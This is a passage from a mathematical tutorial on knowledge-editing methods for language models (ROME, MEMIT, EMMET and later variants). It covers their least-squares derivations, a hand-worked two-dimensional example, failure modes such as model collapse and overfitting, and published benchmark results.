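Substituting the update into the preservation term gives the least damage with which any matrix can store the new fact exactly:

$$\mathrm{tr}(\Delta C_0 \Delta^T) = \frac{1}{s^2}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(r\,k^T C_0^{-1} C_0\, C_0^{-1} k\, r^T\big) = \frac{\lVert r \rVert^2}{s}.$$

The damage grows with the square of the residual, so a target value twice as far from the current output costs four times as much. It falls as the leverage rises. In terms of the eigenvectors $u_i$ and eigenvalues $\mu_i$ of $C_0$,

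$$s = \sum_i \frac{(u_i^T k)^2}{\mu_i}, \qquad \Delta u_i = \Lambda\,\frac{u_i^T k}{\mu_i}.$$

The leverage is large when the key has a sizable component in a direction with little energy, and by the second formula, the edit makes most of its change in that direction. A key that lies entirely in directions common to all text has low leverage, so rewriting its value greatly increases the error on the old associations.

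The term "leverage" comes from regression analysis, where it measures how unusual a data point's inputs are. The leverages of the $n$ sampled keys add up to $\sum_j k_j^T C_0^{-1} k_j = \mathrm{tr}(C_0^{-1} C_0) = d_k$, so their average is $d_k/n$. If the new key has this average leverage, the damage is $n\lVert r\rVert^2/d_k$ over the whole sample, or $\lVert r\rVert^2/d_k$ per token. For GPT-2 XL, where $d_k = 6{,}400$, the squared change on an average token is then 1/6,400 of the squared change at the edited key, and the typical change is about 1/80 the size of the intended one. This is a large part of why a single edit can leave ordinary text nearly untouched, although the average does not rule out much larger changes for keys close to the edited one.

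*ManiEdit* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) derives the same formula for the minimum damage and uses it to choose which tokens supply the keys. This choice is possible because the method writes whole passages into a model instead of triples. Earlier methods for long texts cut the passage into chunks and took the last token of each, while ManiEdit selects tokens with high leverage. When Liu and colleagues removed this step, the overlap between the edited model's answers and the reference text fell in all six combinations of model and dataset, by an average of 3.8 points on ROUGE-L, a measure of shared word sequences. The full method scored between 30 and 39 on this measure.

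High leverage is reassuring only if the sample used to compute $C_0$ is representative. A key can have high leverage merely because the sample contains little text that uses its direction, such as program code in a sample from Wikipedia. In that case, the formula underestimates the damage.

### What the multiplier measures

The smallest possible value of the objective, as a function of the residual, is $\lVert r\rVert^2/(2s)$, and its gradient with respect to $r$ is $r/s$, which equals $\Lambda$. Each multiplier in $\Lambda$ is therefore the rate at which half the damage grows as the corresponding entry of the target moves further from the original output. Economists call such a rate a shadow price. An output entry that the edit leaves unchanged has $r_i = 0$ and a multiplier of zero, so a small change to it adds almost no damage. The multiplier then grows in proportion to the change.

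### A worked example

A layer with two inputs and two outputs is enough to check all of these formulas by hand. Let $W_0$ be the identity matrix, so that the layer returns every key unchanged, and let there be two preserved keys, $(3, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. Then

$$C_0 = \begin{pmatrix} 9 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad C_0^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1/9 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The new fact has the key $k = (1, 1)$ and the target value $v = (1, 3)$. The old matrix returns $(1, 1)$, so the residual is $r = (0, 2)$: the first output is already right, and the second must rise by 2. The remaining quantities follow in order:

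$$C_0^{-1}k = \begin{pmatrix} 1/9 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad s = \frac19 + 1 = \frac{10}{9}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{r}{s} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1.8 \end{pmatrix},$$

$$\Delta = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1.8 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1/9 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0.2 & 1.8 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \hat W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.2 & 2.8 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The edited matrix returns $(1, 3)$ for the new key, as required. For the preserved key $(3, 0)$ it returns $(3, 0.6)$ instead of $(3, 0)$, and for $(0, 1)$ it returns $(0, 2.8)$ instead of $(0, 1)$. The squared changes are 0.36 and 3.24. Their sum, 3.6, equals $\lVert r\rVert^2/s = 4/(10/9)$.

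We can check the multiplier too by raising the second entry of the target from 3 to 3.1. The damage increases from 3.6 to 3.969, and half of that increase is about 0.18, which is 0.1 times the multiplier of 1.8.

A natural alternative is to change the weights as little as possible. The update with the smallest norm that satisfies the constraint is

$$\frac{r\,k^T}{k^T k} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

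It changes the output for $(3, 0)$ by 3 and the output for $(0, 1)$ by 1, so its damage is $9 + 1 = 10$, almost three times that of ROME's update. Its norm is 1.41, compared with 1.81 for ROME's update. ROME's update is larger but does less damage because it puts most of the change on the second input, where the preserved keys have less energy.

Every update that meets the constraint without touching the first output has a second row of the form $(a,\ 2-a)$, and its damage is

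$$9a^2 + (2-a)^2 = 3.6 + 10\,(a - 0.2)^2.$$

The damage is smallest at $a = 0.2$, which is the ROME update, while the smallest-norm update has $a = 1$. Limiting the size of weight changes can increase the damage. If no weight may change by more than 1, the only possible update has $a = 1$ and a damage of 10. Capped fine-tuning imposes this kind of limit on every weight.

### ROME's results with single edits

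Besides GPT-2 XL, where ROME's overall score on CounterFact was 89.2, Meng and colleagues edited GPT-J, on 2,000 records. Their comparison there included MEND, an editor that trains auxiliary networks to predict the weight change:

| Method on GPT-J | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 | 23.6 |
| Fine-tuning of one layer | 100.0 | 96.6 | 10.3 | 25.5 |
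| Fine-tuning with a cap on each weight's change | 99.6 | 47.9 | 78.6 | 68.7 |
| MEND | 97.4 | 53.6 | 53.9 | 63.2 |
| ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 | 91.5 |

These results stood out in 2022 because no other method in the comparison did well on both generalization and specificity. They also held for smaller models, with scores of 87.4 on GPT-2 Medium and 88.2 on GPT-2 Large. Gupta and colleagues later repeated single edits on 1,000 facts with a more stable implementation of ROME and got scores of 89.6 on GPT-2 XL, 92.3 on GPT-J and 91.7 on Llama-2-7B.

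Because the efficacy test is lenient, Meng and colleagues also measured the difference between the probabilities of the new and the old object. After ROME edits to GPT-J, the new object's probability was higher by 99.4 percentage points on the edited prompt and by 74.1 points on paraphrases. On prompts about neighboring subjects, the correct object's margin shrank from 7.3 points to 5.2. Specificity fell only from 83.0 to 78.9, because in most cases the margin shrank without changing sign.

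The near-perfect efficacy doesn't support the least-squares part of the method, because any matrix that satisfies $\Delta k = r$ gives the layer the same output for the new key. That includes the smallest-norm update, which did almost three times the damage in the worked example. Only the effects on other keys can show whether $C_0$ helps, and the table doesn't test this cleanly. In GPT-2 XL, ROME edited layer 18, plain fine-tuning edited layer 1, and capped fine-tuning edited layer 0. Meng and colleagues chose the two fine-tuning layers by searching for the best results, so the comparison is fair to the rival methods, but it doesn't separate the effect of the formula from the effects of the layer edited and of how each method finds its target.

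Text generated by the edited models reveals effects that the scores miss. After an edit placed Liberty Island in Scotland, GPT-2 XL described its surroundings as including Loch Lomond, so the model had connected the new fact with others it had stored. After an edit made Microsoft the developer of the video game Sonic Drift 2, the model wrote that Microsoft had long used the game as a standard for Microsoft Office. The constraint replaces the layer's whole output for the subject's key, including anything else that output conveyed about the subject, and in this case the model seems to have lost the information that Sonic Drift 2 is a game.

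### Many facts at once

The derivation extends to a batch of $N$ facts almost without change. Let the columns of $K_E$ be the new keys and the columns of $V_E$ their target values, and collect the residuals in $R = V_E - W_0 K_E$. There is now a vector of multipliers for each fact, so $\Lambda$ becomes a matrix with $N$ columns, and the Lagrangian is

$$L(\Delta, \Lambda) = \tfrac12\,\mathrm{tr}(\Delta C_0 \Delta^T) - \mathrm{tr}\big(\Lambda^T(\Delta K_E - R)\big).$$

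Setting the gradient to zero gives $\Delta C_0 = \Lambda K_E^T$, and therefore $\Delta = \Lambda K_E^T C_0^{-1}$. The constraint $\Delta K_E = R$ then becomes $\Lambda D = R$, where

$$D = K_E^T C_0^{-1} K_E$$

is a matrix with $N$ rows and $N$ columns that takes the place of the leverage. If $D$ has an inverse, the update is

$$\Delta = R\,D^{-1} K_E^T C_0^{-1}.$$

Gupta and colleagues call the editor that uses this formula EMMET (Equality-constrained Mass Model Editing in a Transformer). With one fact, $D$ is the number $s$ and the formula reduces to ROME's. The update is correct in the EMMET paper, but the project page has an extra factor $K_E^T C_0^{-1}$ directly after the residual, so the matrix dimensions no longer match.

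The damage follows by the same substitution as before:

$$\mathrm{tr}(\Delta C_0 \Delta^T) = \mathrm{tr}\big(R D^{-1} K_E^T C_0^{-1} C_0\, C_0^{-1} K_E D^{-1} R^T\big) = \mathrm{tr}(R D^{-1} R^T).$$

The diagonal entries of $D$ are the leverages of the new keys, and the entry $D_{ij} = k_i^T C_0^{-1} k_j$ measures the overlap between two of them. Because of these overlaps, adding up a separate ROME update for each fact would not produce the target outputs. The update for fact $i$ would also change the output for key $j$, by $r_i D_{ij}/D_{ii}$. The factor $D^{-1}$ corrects for this, as the pseudoinverse corrected for crosstalk in Kohonen's memory. If $C_0$ is the identity matrix, the update is $R K_E^{+}$, which is Kohonen's 1973 solution applied to the residuals. If none of the new keys overlap, $D$ is diagonal, and the separate updates add up to the joint update and their damages to its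 total damage.

Bau and colleagues had already allowed several keys in an edit to their image generators. They restricted the weight change to combinations of the directions $C_0^{-1}k_i$, which is the same form used here, but they searched numerically for the coefficients, whereas the formula gives them as $\Lambda$.

### When the constraints can be met

The equation $\Delta K_E = R$ has a solution for every choice of targets only if the new keys are linearly independent. Suppose that $k_3 = k_1 + k_2$. Every matrix then maps $k_3$ to the sum of its outputs for $k_1$ and $k_2$, so a third fact with any other target cannot be stored exactly. If its target equals that sum, the third constraint is redundant and can be dropped. When $C_0$ is invertible, $D$ is invertible if and only if the new keys are linearly independent. Gupta and colleagues note that an editor can check for independence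 in advance and remove the offending facts from the batch.

At most $d_k$ keys can be independent, which limits the size of an exact batch. With $d_k$ independent keys, $K_E$ is square and invertible, so $\hat W = V_E K_E^{-1}$ is the only matrix that meets the constraints. This solution does not depend on $C_0$ or $W_0$, so preservation no longer affects the result.

In the worked example $d_k$ is 2, so a second independent constraint is enough to reach this point. Suppose that the edit must also leave the output for $(1, 0)$ exactly as it is. Both constraints together require

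$$\hat W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Delta = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The formula for many facts agrees. With $K_E$ and $R$ for these two constraints,

$$D = \begin{pmatrix} 10/9 & 1/9 \\ 1/9 & 1/9 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad D^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 10 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad R = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

and $\mathrm{tr}(R D^{-1} R^T) = 4$. The preserved key $(3, 0)$ now keeps its output, but the output for $(0, 1)$ rises by 2 instead of 1.8, and the total damage goes up from 3.6 to 4. A constraint can therefore increase the damage even when its own residual is zero, because it takes away some of the freedom to spread the change.

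Gupta and colleagues tested EMMET with batches of up to 10,000 facts on three models, including GPT-2 XL, whose keys have 6,400 entries. Ten thousand such keys can't be linearly independent, so $D$ has no inverse, and in general no matrix stores all the facts exactly. EMMET can compute an update for such a batch only because it modifies $D$ first.

### Nearly parallel keys

Well below the limit, keys that are independent but almost parallel can make a batch very costly. Take the worked example again, with the new fact $(1, 1) \to (1, 3)$, and require this time that the output for a close neighbor, $(1,\ 1.1)$, stay as it was. The second row $(a, b)$ of the update must satisfy

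$$a + b = 2, \qquad a + 1.1\,b = 0.$$

The solution is $a = 22$ and $b = -20$, and the damage is $9 \times 484 + 400 = 4{,}756$. This is more than a thousand times the damage from the single edit, even though the second constraint only protects an existing output.

The formula for one fact explains why. If an update satisfies the constraints for two keys, it also changes the output for their difference, $k_2 - k_1$, by $r_2 - r_1$. The damage of the pair can't be smaller than the damage of that change on its own:

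$$\text{damage} \;\ge\; \frac{\lVert r_2 - r_1 \rVert^2}{(k_2 - k_1)^T C_0^{-1} (k_2 - k_1)}.$$

The denominator is the leverage of a very short vector. Halving the distance between the keys divides this leverage by four and so quadruples the bound, unless the residuals also move closer together. Nearly parallel keys are harmless when their targets agree. In the example, ROME's single edit already raises the second output for $(1,\ 1.1)$ by 2.18, so a second fact that required exactly this rise would add no further damage.

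*MEMIT-Merge* (Dong, Shen and Xia, 2025) reports the conflict in MEMIT, which may miss its targets. Edits failed more often when the keys in a batch were closer together.

The same problem appears in the eigenvalues of $D$. If $q_i$ are its unit eigenvectors and $\delta_i$ the corresponding eigenvalues, the damage is $\sum_i \lVert R q_i \rVert^2 / \delta_i$. A small eigenvalue corresponds to a combination of new keys that nearly cancels out. For the two keys above, the eigenvalues are about 2.43 and 0.00046, a ratio of roughly 5,300. A matrix with a large ratio is ill-conditioned, which means that inverting it on a computer magnifies rounding errors. Gupta and colleagues report that $D$ was usually invertible in their experiments but often ill-conditioned.

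More digits reduce rounding errors, which is why Kwon and colleagues compute the edits with 64-bit numbers even though they load their models with 16-bit ones. The damage of 4,756 in the example would remain even with exact arithmetic, because it comes from requiring two very different changes for two very similar keys.

EMMET addresses both by replacing $D$ with $D + 0.1\,I$ before inverting it. Gupta and colleagues introduced the added term to stabilize the computation and settled on 0.1 after trials with several batch sizes. It raises every eigenvalue by 0.1, so none can be close to zero and the inverse always exists. But the edited matrix no longer meets the constraint. Its outputs for the new keys change by

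$$\Delta K_E = R\,(D + 0.1\,I)^{-1} D = R - 0.1\,R\,(D + 0.1\,I)^{-1}$$

instead of $R$. For the single fact in the worked example, the second output rises by 1.83 instead of 2. For the two near-parallel keys, the damage drops from 4,756 to about 0.8, but the outputs rise by 0.88 and 0.95 where the constraints required 2 and 0. The edit has settled on a compromise between the two facts and stores neither of them.

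The scale of $C_0$ also affects how far the edit falls short, although it has no effect on an exact edit. For one fact, the update supplies a fraction $s/(s + 0.1)$ of the residual. If $C_0$ is an average over the sampled tokens, a key of average leverage in GPT-2 XL has $s = 6{,}400$, and the shortfall is negligible. If $C_0$ is instead a sum over 44 million tokens, the same key has $s \approx 0.00015$, and the update would supply less than 0.2% of the residual.

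## How the new key and its target value are computed

ROME's formula finds the best matrix for a given key and target value, so that pair limits how good an edit can be. The key comes from running the model on a few short texts. The target value has no formula and comes from gradient descent, which takes most of the computing time.

### Averaging the key

The key at the last token of "Space Needle" varies with the text before the name, because attention has already mixed in information from earlier tokens. To get one key for many contexts, Meng and colleagues let the model generate short random texts $x_1, \dots, x_N$, put the subject's name after each, and average the keys at its last token:

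$$\bar k = \frac1N \sum_j k_j, \qquad k_j = k(x_j + \text{subject}).$$

The main text of the ROME paper describes 50 prefixes of 2 to 10 tokens, while its appendix describes 20, half of them 5 tokens long and half 10. The exact number matters little, since the overall score for GPT-2 XL stayed at 89.2 with 60 prefixes, but using none lowered it to 86.1. Part of that drop may come from the test, because CounterFact's paraphrases often open with an unrelated sentence, such as "It is found in the Indomalayan realm" before a question about a football player.

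The constraint is now $\hat W \bar k = v$, and $\bar k$ is a vector that no actual prompt need produce. For the key of a single prompt, the edited layer returns

$$\hat W k_j = v + W_0(k_j - \bar k) + (c_j - 1)\,r, \qquad c_j = \frac{\bar k^T C_0^{-1} k_j}{\bar k^T C_0^{-1} \bar k},$$

where $c_j$ is the fraction of the residual that this prompt receives. Over the $N$ prefixes the two error terms average to zero, so the edit hits its target on average but can miss it on every single prompt.

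How far the edit misses its target for each prompt depends on the direction in which the keys vary. In the worked example, suppose the edited key $(1, 1)$ was the average of $(1,\ 0.8)$ and $(1,\ 1.2)$. The prompts with those two keys would receive 82% and 118% of the residual. If the keys had been $(0.8,\ 1)$ and $(1.2,\ 1)$, which differ in the entry where the preserved keys have more energy, the prompts would receive 98% and 102%. Liu, Si and colleagues measured the same effect in a real model when they reworded prompts.

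### Searching for the target value

Let $P_z$ be the model's predictions when a vector $z$ replaces the layer's output at the subject's last token. Meng and colleagues choose as the target value $v$ the vector $z$ that minimizes

$$-\frac1N \sum_j \log P_z(o^* \mid x_j + p) \;+\; D_{KL}\big(P_z(\cdot \mid p')\,\big\|\,P(\cdot \mid p')\big).$$

The first term is small when the model gives the new object $o^*$ a high probability after the edited prompt $p$, whichever random prefix comes before it. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's predictions before and after the replacement on one other prompt, $p'$ = "{subject} is a". It is zero when the two probability distributions agree and grows as they differ more. After an edit that places the Space Needle in Paris, the model should still describe it as a tower. The recent editor *MetaKE* (2026) keeps this prompt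 and adds a penalty for distance from the first target found.

The search runs for at most 20 steps and stops early once the loss reaches 0.05, which requires an average probability of about 95% for the new object. No weights change during the search. Because $z$ passes through all the remaining layers before it affects a prediction, the loss is not a quadratic function of $z$, and the result depends on the starting point, step size and stopping rule. It also depends on the weight of the KL term, which is 100 in the ROME paper's appendix and 0.0625 in the settings the MEMIT paper lists for ROME on GPT-J.

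ROME's matrix is therefore optimal only for the target value that the search finds. The least possible damage for that target is $\lVert r \rVert^2/s$, and the search determines $r$. Many other target vectors would also make the model produce the new object, and some of them would do less damage.

### MEMIT's target

MEMIT edits several layers, so Meng and colleagues search for a vector $\delta$ to add to the hidden state $h$ at the last edited layer. The published objective contains only the first of ROME's two terms. Instead of using the second term, they keep the target close to the original state by limiting the norm of $\delta$ to at most 0.75 times the norm of $h$ in GPT-J and 0.3 times in GPT-NeoX, a 20-billion-parameter model.

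In GPT-J, the program then spreads $\delta$ across layers 3 to 8. Layer 3's target is its current output plus one sixth of $\delta$. After editing that layer, the program runs the model again, measures how much of the change is still missing at layer 8, and assigns one fifth of that to layer 4. It repeats this for each layer up to layer 8, whose target includes all of the remaining change. For 10,000 facts, the searches for $\delta$ took about 6.5 hours and the weight updates 0.9 hours.

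Dividing the difference this way treats a vector written at layer 3 as if it reached layer 8 unchanged, although it alters what the layers in between compute. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Backward Spreading to Forward Replay*, propose searching for the target at the first edited layer instead. Running the model forward from there gives the hidden states that the later layers should produce. They report more accurate targets with the same amount of compute.

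Targets also affect how much the edits in a batch disturb everything else. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Capacity Allocation at the Source*, point out that the combined effect of two rank-one updates depends on the inner product of their residuals. They derive this for the size of the weight change, but the preservation term has the same factor. For $\Delta_a = r_a u_a^T$ and $\Delta_b = r_b u_b^T$, the damage of the sum is the two separate damages plus

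$$2\,(r_a^T r_b)\,(u_a^T C_0\, u_b).$$

If the residuals are orthogonal, this term is zero, but the edits can still interfere because each can add a multiple of its own residual to the other's output.

Each fact's residual is found in a separate search, without access to the other residuals, so Chen and colleagues add a penalty on the sum of the absolute values of the residual's entries. This pushes small entries toward zero, and two residuals with few large entries are less likely to overlap. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the penalty reduced the average size of the inner product between residuals from 541 to 251, while the loss on the new object rose only from 0.0152 to 0.0161. When MEMIT wrote 2,000 facts in one batch with the same weight-update formula, the penalty raised the share of edits for which the model generated the new object from 92.3% to 99.9%. On prompts that the edits should not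 affect, the model's top prediction matched the unedited model's in 70.0% of cases, up from 41.9% without the penalty.

### Several facts about one subject

In a GPT-style model, the hidden state at a token depends only on that token and the ones before it. The key at the end of "John Smith" is therefore the same whether the prompt continues with "'s father is" or "'s employer is", and the relation can only affect the target value. Two edits about John Smith then require two different outputs for the same key, which no matrix can produce. The closest least-squares fit returns the average of the two targets, and if the edits are made one after the other, the second target replaces the first.

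The MEMIT paper excludes conflicting requests from a batch, but it counts two requests as conflicting only if they share both subject and relation. A batch can therefore still contain requests that share only a subject, though this is rare in CounterFact because it has only about 1.1 records per subject.

Dong and colleagues tested it directly. They collected facts about people from Wikidata, one for each of 100 relations, and made two versions of the set. In one, all the facts were about John Smith. In the other, each was about a different person, with the same relations and objects. These are the percentages of successful edits when they wrote all 100 facts in one batch:

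| Model | MEMIT, 100 subjects | MEMIT, one subject | Merged targets, one subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 100 | 27 | 51 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 100 | 30 | 55 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 99 | 31 | 67 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 99 | 38 | 71 |

When all the facts were about one subject, John Smith, success fell sharply at a batch of only two facts and dropped below 50% at ten. Fine-tuning GPT-J succeeded on 52% of these facts and 47% of the facts about different people, so the John Smith facts were not inherently harder.

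Word order changes the distance between keys, as the explanation predicts. In Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the distance was exactly zero for prompts such as "John Smith's father is". It averaged 10.5 for "The name of the father of John Smith is", where the relation comes first, and was about 26 for different people.

The last column of the table shows MEMIT-Merge, the remedy that Dong and colleagues propose. It searches for a single target value that makes the model produce all the new objects, each after its own prompt. This is possible because later layers can draw different facts from the same output depending on the rest of the prompt, as they do with an unedited model's single output at "John Smith". The abstract mentions success rates above 90%, which must refer to smaller batches, since the best result with 100 facts was 71%.

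Duan, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters*, found the same weakness in sequential edits. They built a dataset of 22,064 records about 4,503 subjects and ran six editors on GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama-2-7B, repeating each test 30 times. ROME, MEMIT and a variant of MEMIT did clearly worse when all the edits shared a subject. Fine-tuning, MEND and a method that edits individual neurons were less effective overall, but sharing a subject hurt them little. In another test, only the first and last edits shared a subject, and the first edit scored much lower than when the last one was about a different subject. With MEMIT on GPT-J, the cosine similarity between the keys of two facts about one subject was close to 1.

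### Single edits that break the model

In early 2024, researchers found that a single ROME edit could ruin a model, sometimes leaving it able only to repeat one word. *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (2024) counted a model as collapsed if its perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts ordinary text, exceeded 1,000. Some single ROME edits from CounterFact caused collapse in each of the three models studied.

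Two groups traced the collapse to ROME's published code: Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, and Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*, a paper also known as *The Fall of ROME*. The derivation uses one key throughout, but the code combined the averaged key $\bar k$ with the key $k^\circ$ of the plain prompt, without a prefix:

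$$\Delta_{\text{code}} = \frac{(v - W_0 k^\circ)\,\bar k^T C_0^{-1}}{\bar k^T C_0^{-1} k^\circ}.$$

Multiplying this by $k^\circ$ gives exactly $v - W_0 k^\circ$. The edit therefore still succeeds on the plain prompt, which is why efficacy scores gave no warning. But the update now points along $C_0^{-1}\bar k$, while the least damaging update for this constraint points along $C_0^{-1}k^\circ$. Its damage is larger than the minimum by the factor

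$$\frac{(\bar k^T C_0^{-1} \bar k)\,(k^{\circ T} C_0^{-1} k^\circ)}{(\bar k^T C_0^{-1} k^\circ)^2}.$$

This factor is 1 when the two keys are parallel, and it grows without limit as the denominator approaches zero. The mixed product can be zero or negative, unlike the leverage in the correct formula, which is always positive.

With the matrix $C_0$ from the worked example, the damage can grow suddenly as $k^\circ$ changes. Let $\bar k = (1, 1)$, and let the edit raise the second output by 2. If $k^\circ = (1,\ 0.9)$, the mixed formula does damage of 4.347, barely above the minimum of 4.343. If $k^\circ = (1,\ {-0.1})$, the denominator is 1/90, and the damage is 36,000, compared with a minimum of 33.

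Yang and colleagues measured these quantities in real models. In GPT-2 XL, the denominator averaged 9.60 for ordinary edits and 0.04 for edits that caused collapse, while the numerators differed by a factor of only about two. The worst edit raised the model's perplexity from 69 to 26,085.

In GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, nearly all the harmful edits had a subject that was a single token at the very start of the prompt. The first token of a text has no earlier tokens to attend to, and its keys in these two models look very different from those at later positions. A random prefix moves the subject away from the start, so $\bar k$ and $k^\circ$ are far apart. Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B avoid this problem because they put a special token before every text, so the subject is never the first token. When Yang and colleagues removed that token, these models collapsed too. They did not find out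 why Llama-2 also collapsed on 21 records whose subjects end in a period.

The correction is to use the same key everywhere. Gupta and colleagues tested both possibilities: r-ROME uses the averaged key, as Meng and colleagues had intended, and p-ROME uses the key of the plain prompt. They made 5,000 separate edits from CounterFact:

| Model and version | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity | Score |
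|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, original code | 99.9 | 96.3 | 75.8 | 89.3 |
| GPT-J, r-ROME | 99.7 | 99.1 | 80.6 | 92.2 |
| GPT-J, p-ROME | 99.9 | 97.0 | 80.0 | 91.4 |
| GPT-2 XL, original code | 99.9 | 96.4 | 75.8 | 89.4 |
| GPT-2 XL, r-ROME | 99.0 | 95.8 | 76.4 | 89.2 |
| GPT-2 XL, p-ROME | 99.7 | 88.7 | 76.3 | 87.2 |

The correction improved the scores in GPT-J but not in GPT-2 XL. Its main benefit is preventing collapse, which matters most when edits accumulate. After 5,000 successive edits to GPT-J, r-ROME scored 80.2 and the original code scored 57.5. In GPT-2 XL, generalization was seven points higher with the averaged key than with p-ROME, which does not average.

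However, with averaging, most edits fail on the plain prompt for the subjects that used to cause collapse. Yang and colleagues made the same correction as r-ROME. The highest perplexity after these edits to GPT-2 XL was 71, but only 5.19% of the edits worked on the plain prompt, compared with 30.59% in GPT-J and 18.65% in Llama-2. The constraint holds for $\bar k$, and the plain prompt's key is so different from $\bar k$ that it receives almost none of the residual. If the leverage of $\bar k$ in these cases is close to the 9.60 of ordinary edits, a product of 0.04 means that the plain prompt receives about 0.4% of the residual.

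Yang and colleagues dealt with this by putting a random prefix before the prompt when they used the edited model. Efficacy then rose to 100% in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J and to 91.27% in Llama-2, but success on paraphrases stayed between 17% and 33%. This workaround requires the user or their software to add the prefix every time.

### Targets that fit one prompt too well

The vector $v$ is chosen to make the new object more likely after one prompt about the subject while limiting changes to the model's predictions after one other prompt. If the subject comes first in the sentence, every question about it produces the same key, so the edited layer adds the whole residual to its output for every question. Whether the model then answers other questions correctly depends on what the residual contains.

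Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing*, tested this with edits such as making Steve Jobs the founder of Microsoft. They then asked questions to which the new object could not be the answer, and measured the average probability that GPT-J gave it anyway, in percent:

| Example of the question | Before the edit | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
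| Which university did the founder of Microsoft attend? | 0.27 | 41.03 | 25.80 |
| When was Microsoft founded? | 0.63 | 54.15 | 33.45 |
| Who is the founder of Amazon? | 0.31 | 2.51 | 0.95 |

Specificity on CounterFact tests the third kind of question, where the damage is small. That score does not cover the second kind, on which the correct answer was more probable than the new object in 80% of cases before the edit and in 7% after ROME. On the first kind, the edit raised the average probability of the correct answer from 5.20% to 17.96%, so part of the new knowledge does carry over. *REACT* (2025) describes the same fault in a model edited to change Luka Doncic's team to the Lakers, which may then answer "Lakers" when asked who he plays with.

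Adding paraphrases of the edited prompt to the search made most of these results worse, because it rewarded predicting the new object after even more prompts about the subject. Adding other facts about the subject helped. Zhang and colleagues' method puts the new fact in the unedited model's prompt, then searches for a target that makes the edited model's internal state and predictions resemble those of the prompted model. With this target, ROME's figure on other questions about the subject fell from 54.15% to 10.18%, while generalization fell from 99.3% to 96.3%.

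Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Path Alignment*, attribute the fault to the search, not the least-squares step. They applied causal tracing to 100 edits and found that an edit greatly increased the influence of the subject's last token on the answer, but increased that of the relation's last token much less. Their method first finds a hidden state at the relation's last token, in a later layer, that leads to the new object, and then looks for a target value at the subject that reproduces this state.

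They scored the results by relation specificity, which falls when the new object interferes with other facts about the same subject. For ROME, this score rose from 45.7% to 72.2% in GPT-2 XL and from 70.7% to 92.2% in Qwen2.5-7B, while efficacy fell by 1.1 and 3.6 points respectively. Because only the target changed, this supports their diagnosis.

With its usual targets, AlphaEdit had a relation specificity of 41.2% in GPT-2 XL, lower than ROME's. With the new targets, it reached 68.4%. AlphaEdit's stricter protection of other keys does little to preserve other facts about the edited subject, because those facts share the key whose value the edit changes.

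## Writing new facts as a penalty instead of a constraint

MEMIT avoids the trouble that dependent or nearly parallel keys cause in an exact batch edit by penalizing errors on the new facts instead of forbidding them. The resulting edit trades off storing the new facts against preserving the old associations.

### MEMIT's update

With the memorization condition turned into a penalty, the objective becomes

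$$\min_{\hat W}\; \lambda\,\lVert \hat W K_0 - W_0 K_0 \rVert_F^2 + \lVert \hat W K_E - V_E \rVert_F^2,$$

where the positive number $\lambda$ sets how much preservation counts against memorization. This is ordinary least squares on an enlarged set of pairs: the old keys with their current outputs, each counted $\lambda$ times, and the new keys with their target values. The best matrix satisfies the normal equations for the whole set,

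$$\hat W\,(\lambda C_0 + K_E K_E^T) = \lambda W_0 C_0 + V_E K_E^T.$$

Writing $\hat W = W_0 + \Delta$ puts $\lambda W_0 C_0$ on both sides, where it cancels. What remains is

$$\Delta\,(\lambda C_0 + K_E K_E^T) = (V_E - W_0 K_E)\,K_E^T = R K_E^T,$$

and therefore

$$\Delta = R K_E^T\,(\lambda C_0 + K_E K_E^T)^{-1}.$$

Meng and colleagues obtain this formula by subtracting the normal equations for the old pairs from those for all the pairs. They fold $\lambda$ into $C_0$, so their version contains only the sum of two matrices. If $C_0$ is invertible, this sum is invertible for any new keys, so the formula still gives the best compromise when a batch contains linearly dependent keys, or even one key with two different targets.

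In the worked example, with preserved keys $(3, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ and the new fact $(1, 1) \to (1, 3)$, setting $\lambda = 1$ gives

$$\lambda C_0 + k k^T = \begin{pmatrix} 10 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Delta = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 2/19 & 18/19 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The second output for the new key rises by $20/19 \approx 1.05$ instead of 2, and the damage is about 1.0 instead of 3.6. The penalty multiplies every entry of the exact update, whose second row was $(0.2,\ 1.8)$, by $10/19$, so the edit is smaller but has the same direction.

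### The identity behind the scaling

This holds for any single fact, and a similar relation holds for batches. Recall that $D = K_E^T C_0^{-1} K_E$ contains the leverages of the new keys and their overlaps. Multiplying out shows that

$$K_E^T C_0^{-1}\,(\lambda C_0 + K_E K_E^T) = \lambda K_E^T + D K_E^T = (\lambda I + D)\,K_E^T.$$

Now multiply from the left by $(\lambda I + D)^{-1}$ and from the right by $(\lambda C_0 + K_E K_E^T)^{-1}$. Both inverses exist, and the result is

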